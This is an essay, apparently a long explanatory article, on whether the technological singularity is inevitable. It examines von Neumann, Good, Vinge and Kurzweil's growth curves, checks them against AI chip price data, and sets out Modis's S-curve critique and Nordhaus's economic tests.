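# Is the technological singularity inevitable, or does it depend on an unlikely breakthrough?

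## What the dispute is about

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast and deep that earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. Some writers think it is inevitable because technology has been speeding up for a long time and they see nothing that would stop it. Others think that it depends on inventing a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people, and that faster computers alone will not produce one. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because the word "singularity" has had two meanings almost from the start.

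### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The term "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it brings to how people live. In his paraphrase, humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark takes up one sentence, which gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

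Von Neumann discussed machines that build better machines separately, in his 1949 lectures on automata, which the blogger lukeprog (2012) quotes in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Von Neumann said that an automaton below a critical size can only build simpler ones, but that above this size each might build others more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive". Ulam's sentence does not connect this idea to the acceleration of technology.

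The statistician I. J. Good turned the idea into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

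This argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everybody at everything. That is a lot to assume, and Good added a step that starts from a machine of human ability. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily. Good replied that if people could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He gave no derivation for this guess about how much extra ability extra spending buys, but the argument needs some such guess if it is to start from a machine of human ability.

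Good did not think the machine would arrive by itself, either. He wrote that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and much of his paper is a theory of how networks of neurons hold memory and meaning. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which its teachers would train by positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child. He still judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his expectation about neural networks has held up fairly well.

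Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, popularized the term "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His website, under *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the idea in print.

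Vinge defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that they would fail because something more intelligent than humans would be driving progress, and it might create still more intelligent successors even faster. He drew an analogy with evolution, in which animals adapt to problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, while humans can run through "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected a similarly large gap between superhuman minds and us.

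Vinge then quoted Ulam's sentence and noted that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" but seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

So there could be a singularity in von Neumann's sense but not in Vinge's if people with ordinary brains produced a century of astonishing inventions and could barely keep up with the results. Vinge described something close to this. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, and hardware would level off. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing in them would ever "wake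 up". He thought people would probably regard this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main advocate of the view that technology accelerates by itself, and he treats this acceleration as a law that covers technology as a whole. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam, 2026) gives Kurzweil's dates as about 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and about 2045 for the fusion of human minds with artificial ones.

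People still confuse the two meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. But Shivam pointed out that Altman's June 2025 essay had described only a "larval version" of such self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Elon Musk agreed that the singularity had arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills". In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity", the same complaint Vinge made about von Neumann.

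### Kinds of growth

Much of the argument is about the shape of growth curves, and writers use "exponential" loosely for anything that grows fast. Vinge, for example, called the singularity "an exponential runaway". The table compares the four shapes that matter here. Each quantity starts at 1, and the columns give its size as time passes.

| Growth | Time 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
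| Exponential, 2^t | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential, 2^(2^(t/2) − 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion |
| Hyperbolic, 10/(10 − t) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |
| S-curve with limit 100, 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 3.9 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each unit of time, so every doubling takes the same time. The "knee" where the curve appears to turn upward depends only on the scale of the graph. In double exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so doublings come faster and faster, but the quantity is still finite at every date.

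Of the four curves, only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where the equation has no finite answer. In the table's example, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the quantity (dx/dt = x²/10), and each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 5 units of time, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The infinite series of intervals adds up to 10, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before the singularity at time 10.

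The hyperbola is also the slowest of the four for most of the way. At time 8 it has reached 5, while the exponential has reached 256. It reaches 100 only at time 9.9 and 1,000 at 9.99. The S-curve causes the opposite confusion, because it starts out almost the same as the exponential (3.9 against 4 at time 2) and its limit shows only later. Someone who has measured only the early part of a curve may not know which kind it is.

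World population is one example. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students used 24 population estimates covering some 2,000 years to produce an equation that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population's doubling time had been shrinking, and if it kept shrinking it would approach zero on that day. The date marked the limit of the model, as Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) put it, and von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Through the 1970s and 1980s the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections. Then birth rates fell, and from about 1993 the actual population fell below the equation's curve.

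A hyperbola fit 2,000 years of data well, but growth stopped following it within the next seventy years. A technological singularity, in the sense of unpredictable upheaval, could still happen without infinite growth. Growth could follow a hyperbola long enough to overturn human life and then flatten out.

### Four claims in one

"The singularity is inevitable" sounds like one claim. It is more useful to treat it as a bundle of four:

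- The trend claim: technological progress as a whole accelerates by itself and will go on doing so.
- The machine-intelligence claim: continued progress, above all in hardware, will produce human-level machine intelligence without a rare discovery.
- The runaway claim: human-level machine intelligence would lead to explosive further progress.
- The no-stopping claim: if a singularity is technically possible, competition will ensure that nobody prevents it.

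A person can accept any of these and reject the others. An economist might believe that technology keeps accelerating but think talk of an intelligence explosion is silly. Good had no doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an explosion, but he thought it only "fairly probable" that people who could build a human-level machine could go on to build an ultraintelligent one.

Anyone who says that a singularity in Vinge's sense is unconditionally inevitable needs all of the last three claims to be true. The trend claim supports the machine-intelligence claim but doesn't establish it, because calculations per dollar measure how much computing people can buy, not whether they know how to use it to build intelligent machines. If someone gives each of the three claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent, which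 is high enough to worry about but far from inevitable. A singularity in von Neumann's sense requires only that the trend claim is true, that the acceleration goes far enough to make our forecasts fail, and that nobody stops it.

Vinge answered the problem of weak links by offering several routes to superhuman intelligence. It might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close connections between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He gave this variety as a further reason for confidence. But having several routes helps only if they can fail independently, and by his own account all but the biological one depend in large part on better hardware.

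People who think a singularity depends on an unlikely breakthrough dispute the machine-intelligence claim. They can accept that chips will keep improving, and even accept the runaway claim that a human-level machine would change everything, while doubting that anyone will build one. They need to argue separately that human-level machine intelligence requires some discovery that money and faster chips do not supply, and that this discovery is improbable.

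A discovery can be necessary without being improbable, as the early texts show. Good believed designers would have to learn more about the brain or about thought, but still considered success more likely than not. Vinge used the word "breakthrough" and expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, yet he was confident it would happen.

Whether a breakthrough is unlikely also depends on the time allowed. If a necessary discovery has a steady 2 percent chance of being made each year, it has roughly a 64 percent chance of being made within fifty years. A claim that the breakthrough is unlikely, or that the singularity is inevitable, is therefore incomplete without a date.

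### A disagreement about history?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) sorted the participants differently, by what they believe about AI and how sure they are. They distinguished "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing.

Strong transformationalists regard the transformation as certain. Fisher and Severini include in this group Vinge, the company heads Altman and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Kurzweil, who has called the singularity our "destiny". Weak transformationalists regard the transformation as likely. Fisher and Severini's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set two conditions, that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both were probable but neither was guaranteed.

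Weak skeptics are willing to make long-run forecasts but disagree about the shape of the curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. A weak skeptic's method may therefore be closer to Kurzweil's than to Boden's.

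According to Fisher and Severini, people disagree about the singularity mostly because of their philosophies of history, and only to a small degree because of the technology. They name three questions on which everybody must take a position and which, they hold, science cannot settle by proof: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. On the last question, they describe three possible worlds. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, the result is stagnation. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and the world heads for a singularity. They criticise S-curves as strongly as exponentials. Modis once fitted an S-curve to early internet adoption and expected it to level off at around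 72 percent of people, but American use now stands at about 92 percent.

Their thesis fits the trend claim well. Nobody can rerun history, and whether it looks like a law, a lucky streak or the lower half of an S-curve depends a good deal on how far back one looks and what one counts. The thesis fits the machine-intelligence claim less well. Whether a machine has "genuine" intelligence may be a question for philosophers, but people can test whether it can do the full range of human intellectual work by giving it that work. Researchers can also measure how abilities change as they add computing power. Such results prove nothing about 2045, but forecasters should adjust their estimates in light of them. Fisher and Severini themselves rely on economists' measurements of research productivity when they make the skeptics' case.

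They also argue that a belief in inevitability gives companies and states a reason to race, since each wants to arrive first, and that no curve captures this effect. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

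## Historical curves of technological progress

Of the four claims, people most often try to prove the trend claim with a graph. Kurzweil has used graphs of how much computing a fixed sum of money buys and of how the gaps between great events have shrunk since the origin of life. He explains both trends by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The computing graphs are much better evidence because anyone can check them against existing machines.

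### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress speeds up through positive feedback, because people use the tools of one generation to make the next, as when engineers design chips on computers. He added a second feedback loop in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases. He regarded biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process, with technology taking over once the pace became too fast for DNA.

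Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can grow exponentially forever. He says that each method of solving a problem, which he calls a "paradigm", follows an S-curve. In his account, when one paradigm nears its limit, people switch to another, which starts a new S-curve from a higher level, and together these curves form an exponential. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was by his count the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

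A critic of Kurzweil therefore has to argue that new technologies will stop replacing those that reach their limits, not just that every exponential runs out. Four past replacements in computing supported Kurzweil's view. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but thought we would not come near that limit in this century.

His main data were the speeds of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, each divided by the machine's price in constant dollars. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upward. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

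Kurzweil extended the acceleration to technology as a whole, estimating that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years; the higher figure comes from counting each whole decade at the rate reached at its end. A bigger problem is that nobody has said how to measure a year of progress, whereas calculations per second can be measured.

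Kurzweil has since weakened the law. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) still described double exponential growth in computing, but the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) describes the trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which is plain exponential growth. According to the 2024 book, a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and the doubling time is about sixteen months. That is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, so by his own figures the growth rate is no longer increasing.

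### The model and its mathematics

Kurzweil's 2001 model relates computing power per dollar, V, to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. He assumed that V is proportional to W, so V = C1·W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together, these assumptions give dW/dt = k·W, where k is a constant. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0·e^(kt), and V also grows exponentially.

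To make the growth rate rise, he let spending on computation grow exponentially too, as e^(at). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times computing per dollar:

dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W

Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left and k·e^(at) on the right, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Adding up this rate from time 0 gives the solution:

W = W0·exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

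This is a true double exponential. Kurzweil solved his own equation incorrectly, and the essay prints V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the printed formula is the same as Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises only linearly, doubling between years 10 and 20 and again by year 40, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential doubles at equal intervals. The error doesn't affect his forecasts, because the curve he fitted to the data has the right form.

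Neither version reaches infinity, and Kurzweil has always said that growth rates would stay finite. His singularity is a period when change is too fast for unaided humans to follow.

The fitted curve is:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The number 3.4 is the factor by which the growth rate of computing per dollar rises in a century, equivalent to about 1.2 percent a year. In the equation, the constant a is also the growth rate of spending, so the fit implies that spending on computation rose only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. Spending actually rose far more than that. In 2005 Kurzweil himself contrasted the handful of computer projects of the 1940s with an industry that took in more than a trillion dollars a year.

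The feedback may well be real, but extra money has bought far less acceleration than it does in the model. One would expect this if improvements become harder to find as engineers use up the easy ones, an effect the equation does not include.

### Checking the curve against today's chips

The fitted curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 for the year 2000 and about 1.1 × 10^17 for the start of 2026. Kurzweil specified that his values from 2000 onward count neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. AI chips, which are built for this kind of arithmetic, are therefore the right machines to compare with the curve.

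The research group Epoch AI found that by the end of 2025, buyers of AI chips got an average of about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second for each dollar they spent. This unit is the number of operations multiplied by the number of binary digits in each. Dividing by 16 converts the figure to operations on 16-bit numbers, a common format for neural networks.

| At the start of 2026 | 16-bit operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against the 2001 curve |
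|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve of 2001 (calculations, no format given) | 1.1 × 10^17 | none |
| Average AI chip bought | 8.8 × 10^13 | about 1,250 times |
| Best value, Google's TPU v6e | 2.3 × 10^14 | about 490 times |

The forecast was too high by a factor of hundreds on any reasonable count. Counting 8-bit operations would double the measured figures, and adjusting for inflation since 2001 would nearly double them again. But Epoch AI's method already raises the figures. It uses peak speeds that real programs seldom reach, leaves out the cost of the server around the chip, and prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

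Still, even a huge error in quantity can mean a fairly short delay. The curve passed the level of today's average AI chip in 2016, so hardware is about ten years behind. The delay is growing because the curve now requires computing per dollar to more than double each year, while Epoch AI finds growth of about 49 percent a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the average chip would reach the curve's 2026 level in about 2044.

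The forecast went wrong in assuming that growth would accelerate. Starting from the curve's value for 2000 and assuming a doubling every two years, the pace of the 1950s and early 1960s, would have given a figure within a factor of about four of today's average. By 2005 Kurzweil was already more cautious. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that his book predicted 10^17 computations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s. To meet even that date, computing per dollar would have to grow by a factor of two to four each year from now on.

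Not everyone thinks the trend has slowed. The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* added a recent graphics chip to Kurzweil's plot and concluded that the trend had continued "essentially unabated" through 2023. It also argued that estimates of a two-to-three-year doubling time are a poor guide to the future. But the newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that, by Kurzweil's own data, computing per dollar in 2023 was two orders of magnitude below his projection. A gap of that size can look small on a graph that spans more than twenty powers of ten.

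Short stretches of data can also mislead in either direction. Epoch AI found that value for money rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who looked only at the later period would think Kurzweil's yearly doubling had returned.

Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits the gains to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements, and designs specialized for AI. Specialized chips could be called the sixth paradigm, replacing Moore's law, or the late phase of the fifth. Kurzweil's law has no rule for deciding which. This makes its account of S-curves hard to test, because any continued growth will look like a successful replacement if people name the paradigms afterwards.

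### From the origin of life to the Internet

Kurzweil's other graph covers billions of years. He listed major events in biology and technology and plotted the time from each to the next against how long ago it happened, with both scales logarithmic. The first cells came some two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The points fall close to a straight line. To show that this did not depend on his choice of events, he combined fifteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same acceleration.

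Theodore Modis, the forecaster who thinks Kurzweil has mistaken an S-curve for an exponential, collected these data himself and acknowledged their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole range with dates.

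Modis also suggested that the acceleration could be an illusion. The farther back people look, the fewer events stand out to them. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. This bias alone could produce a straight line on Kurzweil's graph if it led people to list about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before those. Combining fifteen lists can't correct for the bias, because all their compilers share it.

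A list of innovations could even be used to argue the opposite. Dividing the number of important innovations each year by world population might show a decline, because population has grown so much. That would suggest that each person now contributes less to invention, but not that the world is changing more slowly, since total innovation can rise while innovation per person falls. Any such list also depends on who picks the innovations, and historians may not yet know which recent ones will matter.

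### Why the singularity always looks near

Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from his online book in progress, The Technium, argues that an exponential curve on ordinary axes looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end wherever the graph stops. Philip Winston illustrated this with a curve that seems to turn vertical in thirty years. When he extended it by ten years, the part that had looked vertical flattened out, and the new end looked vertical instead. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves along with us.

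The milestone graph has a related problem. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present, so the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, which put the singularity in the present. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and found a singularity then.

A straight line of this kind means, roughly, that the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the event's age. For example, if an event a million years ago was followed by another 300,000 years later, an event a thousand years ago would be followed by another 300 years later. The gap shrinks to zero as the age does, which makes the growth hyperbolic and puts its infinite point at whatever date the author calls "the present". So the graph can't show when a singularity will happen. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* also studies this acceleration as hyperbolic growth, as part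 of "Big History", which treats cosmic, biological and human history as one story.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepted that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but said that its effects differ. He wrote that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared, but when it doubled from 10 million to 20 million a decade later, it changed the world. He called Drum's extension of the milestone graph "utterly invalid", saying that the graph was only meant to show that acceleration had occurred. He wrote that one may extend a straight line only when time is on a linear scale, and only after checking that new paradigms are available to continue the growth.

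I think the Internet example answers Kelly's general point well, because it shows that a quantity can grow smoothly and still cross a level at which it matters far more. But the date of the singularity then depends on which level of computing would transform the world, and we can't determine that from the shape of the curve. Kurzweil also conceded a lot by restricting the milestone graph to the past. The graph supports the claim that progress has accelerated, subject to the doubts about memory, but it provides no forecast.

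### Milestones that did or did not arrive

Modis made forecasts from the milestones. He grouped 302 events into 28 clusters and assumed that the clusters were equally important. He defined importance as the change an event brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so the change at each milestone is a constant divided by the gap that follows. He then fitted an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve to these values.

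Both curves matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later. This curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time, because the gap between milestones roughly halves each time. The S-curve put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

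The infinite change did not come. Modis wrote in a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that none of the three milestones due by 2018 had appeared either. This second failure is less clear-cut, because an enthusiast could count the smartphone as the milestone for 2009 and deep learning as the one for 2015, and no agreed rule would exclude them.

Modis's own forecast has not held up well. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast from his S-curve. He now uses fourteen milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, and expects the next around 2050. The new curve fits the first thirteen closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). But he has moved the peak of change from the mid-1990s to around the arrival of AI, so a close fit to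 past events evidently did not keep the forecast from changing when he added one more.

### How far away is the ceiling?

Modis's more general argument is that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the amount remaining before the ceiling. When the curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the difference is about 1 percent, too small to detect in historical data. At 13 percent of the ceiling, it is 15 percent, which Modis thinks most people would notice.

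A ceiling a hundred times above today's level leaves almost no trace in today's data. This is a serious problem both for anyone who extrapolates an exponential and for anyone who claims to see the ceiling. Modis tried to get around it by arguing that a process must reach roughly a tenth of its ceiling before it seriously affects society, and that anything already transforming the world can therefore grow at most about fourteenfold. He supported this with US oil production, world population and Moore's law, but he had set the ceiling in the Moore's law fit himself.

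His rule fits computing poorly. In 1970 computers already handled payrolls and had helped take people to the Moon, yet on Kurzweil's fitted curve computing power per dollar rose more than a millionfold over the next thirty years. In 2012 Modis expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold before leveling off. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, and about 37 times as much per dollar. Performance is not the same as transistor count, but these gains are hard to reconcile with a technology close to exhaustion.

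S-curves work better when growth has an obvious limit. Modis fitted one to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988 and projected that they would level off at about 2.3 percent of all deaths in the 1990s, which they did. A share of deaths cannot exceed 100 percent, and a disease can run out of people to infect. The limit on computing per dollar is much less clear. Modis suggests it is demand, since drivers stopped wanting ever faster cars, but buyers of AI chips show no sign of this yet. Their quarterly spending rose from about $4 billion to $60 billion between early 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's data.

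He replies that Kurzweil's chain of paradigms itself follows an S-curve, with a ceiling that no new paradigm can raise. Kurzweil agrees, but expects technology to reach that ceiling only after the singularity. They disagree about how high the ceiling is, and neither can determine this from the part of the curve that already exists.

### What a fitted curve can establish

People extrapolated accelerating progress long before computers existed. According to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. By 1909 he had extended it to human thought, and he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

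Recent progress in AI is not a reason to credit Adams for his date of 2025. The world did not reach infinite progress that year, and if something like a singularity does come soon, the reasons will have little to do with coal. Adams had no knowledge of computers. Coal that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so he also had to assume that the doublings would come faster over time.

A curve that fits past data well is also evidence about the near future. Computing per dollar has risen for more than a century, through two world wars and several complete changes of technology, so there is little reason to expect it to stop next year. Forecasters can be confident partly because of this long record and partly because they know that the growth is sustained by companies that keep spending and engineers who keep finding improvements. Knowing these causes also lets them watch for signs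 that the causes are weakening.

Uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over longer periods. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for recent growth in computing per dollar runs from 36 to 66 percent a year. If growth stayed within that range until 2045, computing per dollar would improve by a factor of between about 350 and 15,000. Kurzweil's 2001 curve gives a factor of about 20 million over the same period. Fitting past data more carefully cannot settle which of these is right, because the answer depends on future spending and discoveries.

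Even a perfect forecast of computing per dollar would not settle the claim about machine intelligence. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that the software matters even more. He expected researchers to get the software largely by studying the brain and copying its design, but trends in computing prices cannot confirm that this research will succeed.

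## Economic statistics and the spread of technology

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) reports that computing has become millions of billions of times faster and cheaper since the nineteenth century, but that American business productivity grew by an average of only 1.3 percent a year between 1949 and 2014. The growth rate fell slightly over that period.

Computing has improved faster than almost anything else people make, yet for most of its history the economy around it has grown at an ordinary pace. This is a difficulty for the trend claim, because a singularity in von Neumann's sense requires rapid technological progress to change how people live, even if machines never reach human-level intelligence.

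### When cheap computing speeds up everything else

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), explained this by asking how spending changes when prices fall. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy twice as much, they spend the same as before. If they buy three times as much, their spending rises by half, and if they buy one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand. It is above one when a lower price raises total spending and below one when it reduces total spending.

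If the elasticity stays above one, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, and the whole economy starts to grow about as fast as computing. Quiggin thought computing had already taken over communications, where annual progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent to about 70 percent around 1990 as they became digital. If the elasticity stays below one, computing becomes almost free and stops contributing to growth, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Steady growth of about 3 percent a year requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a "knife-edge". He suggested that many problems might resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. That could keep the elasticity near one.

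Nordhaus built a similar idea into a growth model. On the demand side, he divided consumer goods into information and everything else. The ratio of spending on information to spending on other goods grows at the rate

(σ − 1) × (h1 − h2)

Here h1 and h2 are the rates of productivity growth in the two sectors, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever becomes relatively cheaper. If σ is 1.25 and productivity grows 10 percentage points a year faster in the information sector, the ratio rises 2.5 percent a year. Nordhaus found that this nearly matched the actual data for computers, whose share rose from 2.0 percent in 2000 to 2.6 percent a decade later. But that shift raised overall growth by only about 0.06 percentage points over the decade. At the same pace, computers would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

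On the supply side, firms combine labor with "information capital" such as computers and software. The quality of this capital, A, improves at a constant rate h. If σ between capital and labor is above one, capital's share of income climbs toward 100 percent and labor hardly limits production any more. Output is then c·A·K, where K is the amount of capital and c is a constant. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output, the growth rate becomes

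g = h + s·c·A

Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, so output follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's 2001 model. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because capital produces more capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, with a fixed workforce, σ at 1.25 and quality improving 10 percent a year, growth exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years. If σ is below one, the workforce limits growth, and growth per person falls toward zero.

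### Seven tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus listed seven signs that should appear in US data as such a singularity approached.

| Sign to look for | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods with falling prices | In 89 categories from 1929 to 2012, spending moved slightly toward goods with rising prices | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Slight decline since 1949 | Negative |
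| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | The decline slowed from 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6 percent in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012 | Positive |
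| Wages grow faster | Growth slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Nordhaus counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. His simulation reached that rate when capital received about 80 percent of income. He estimated from the recent trend that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, and that information's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach the level needed for a singularity. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", but called this tentative and suggested that others keep running the tests. The study appeared in a journal in 2021, but the data in the working paper end between 2012 and 2014, before the present AI boom.

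Some of these tests are more informative than others. The lack of a rise in productivity growth is weak evidence, because in the early stages of the process growth might speed up by only a few hundredths of a percentage point per decade, too little to detect in figures that swing by whole points. The two tests based on shares of income and spending are better, since they hardly depend on how statisticians adjust for quality, and both came out positive. But some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement errors. The demand-side result is also less clear for recent years. From 1990 to 2013, spending moved toward goods that were getting cheaper, but the effect was not statistically significant.

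A more basic difficulty is that σ depends on how well machines can replace people, which can change, and past data show only how well past machines could do so. Nordhaus wrote that for computers to bring about a singularity, AI would have to take on all human activities, including reading bedtime stories and changing flat tires. A human-level machine might raise σ within a few years, and no trend from before 2014 would have predicted the change. His results are good evidence that cheap computing had not been enough by itself to bring about a singularity, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone will build a human-level machine.

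### The effort behind a steady curve

The trend claim also assumes that progress keeps itself going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could hire. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number.

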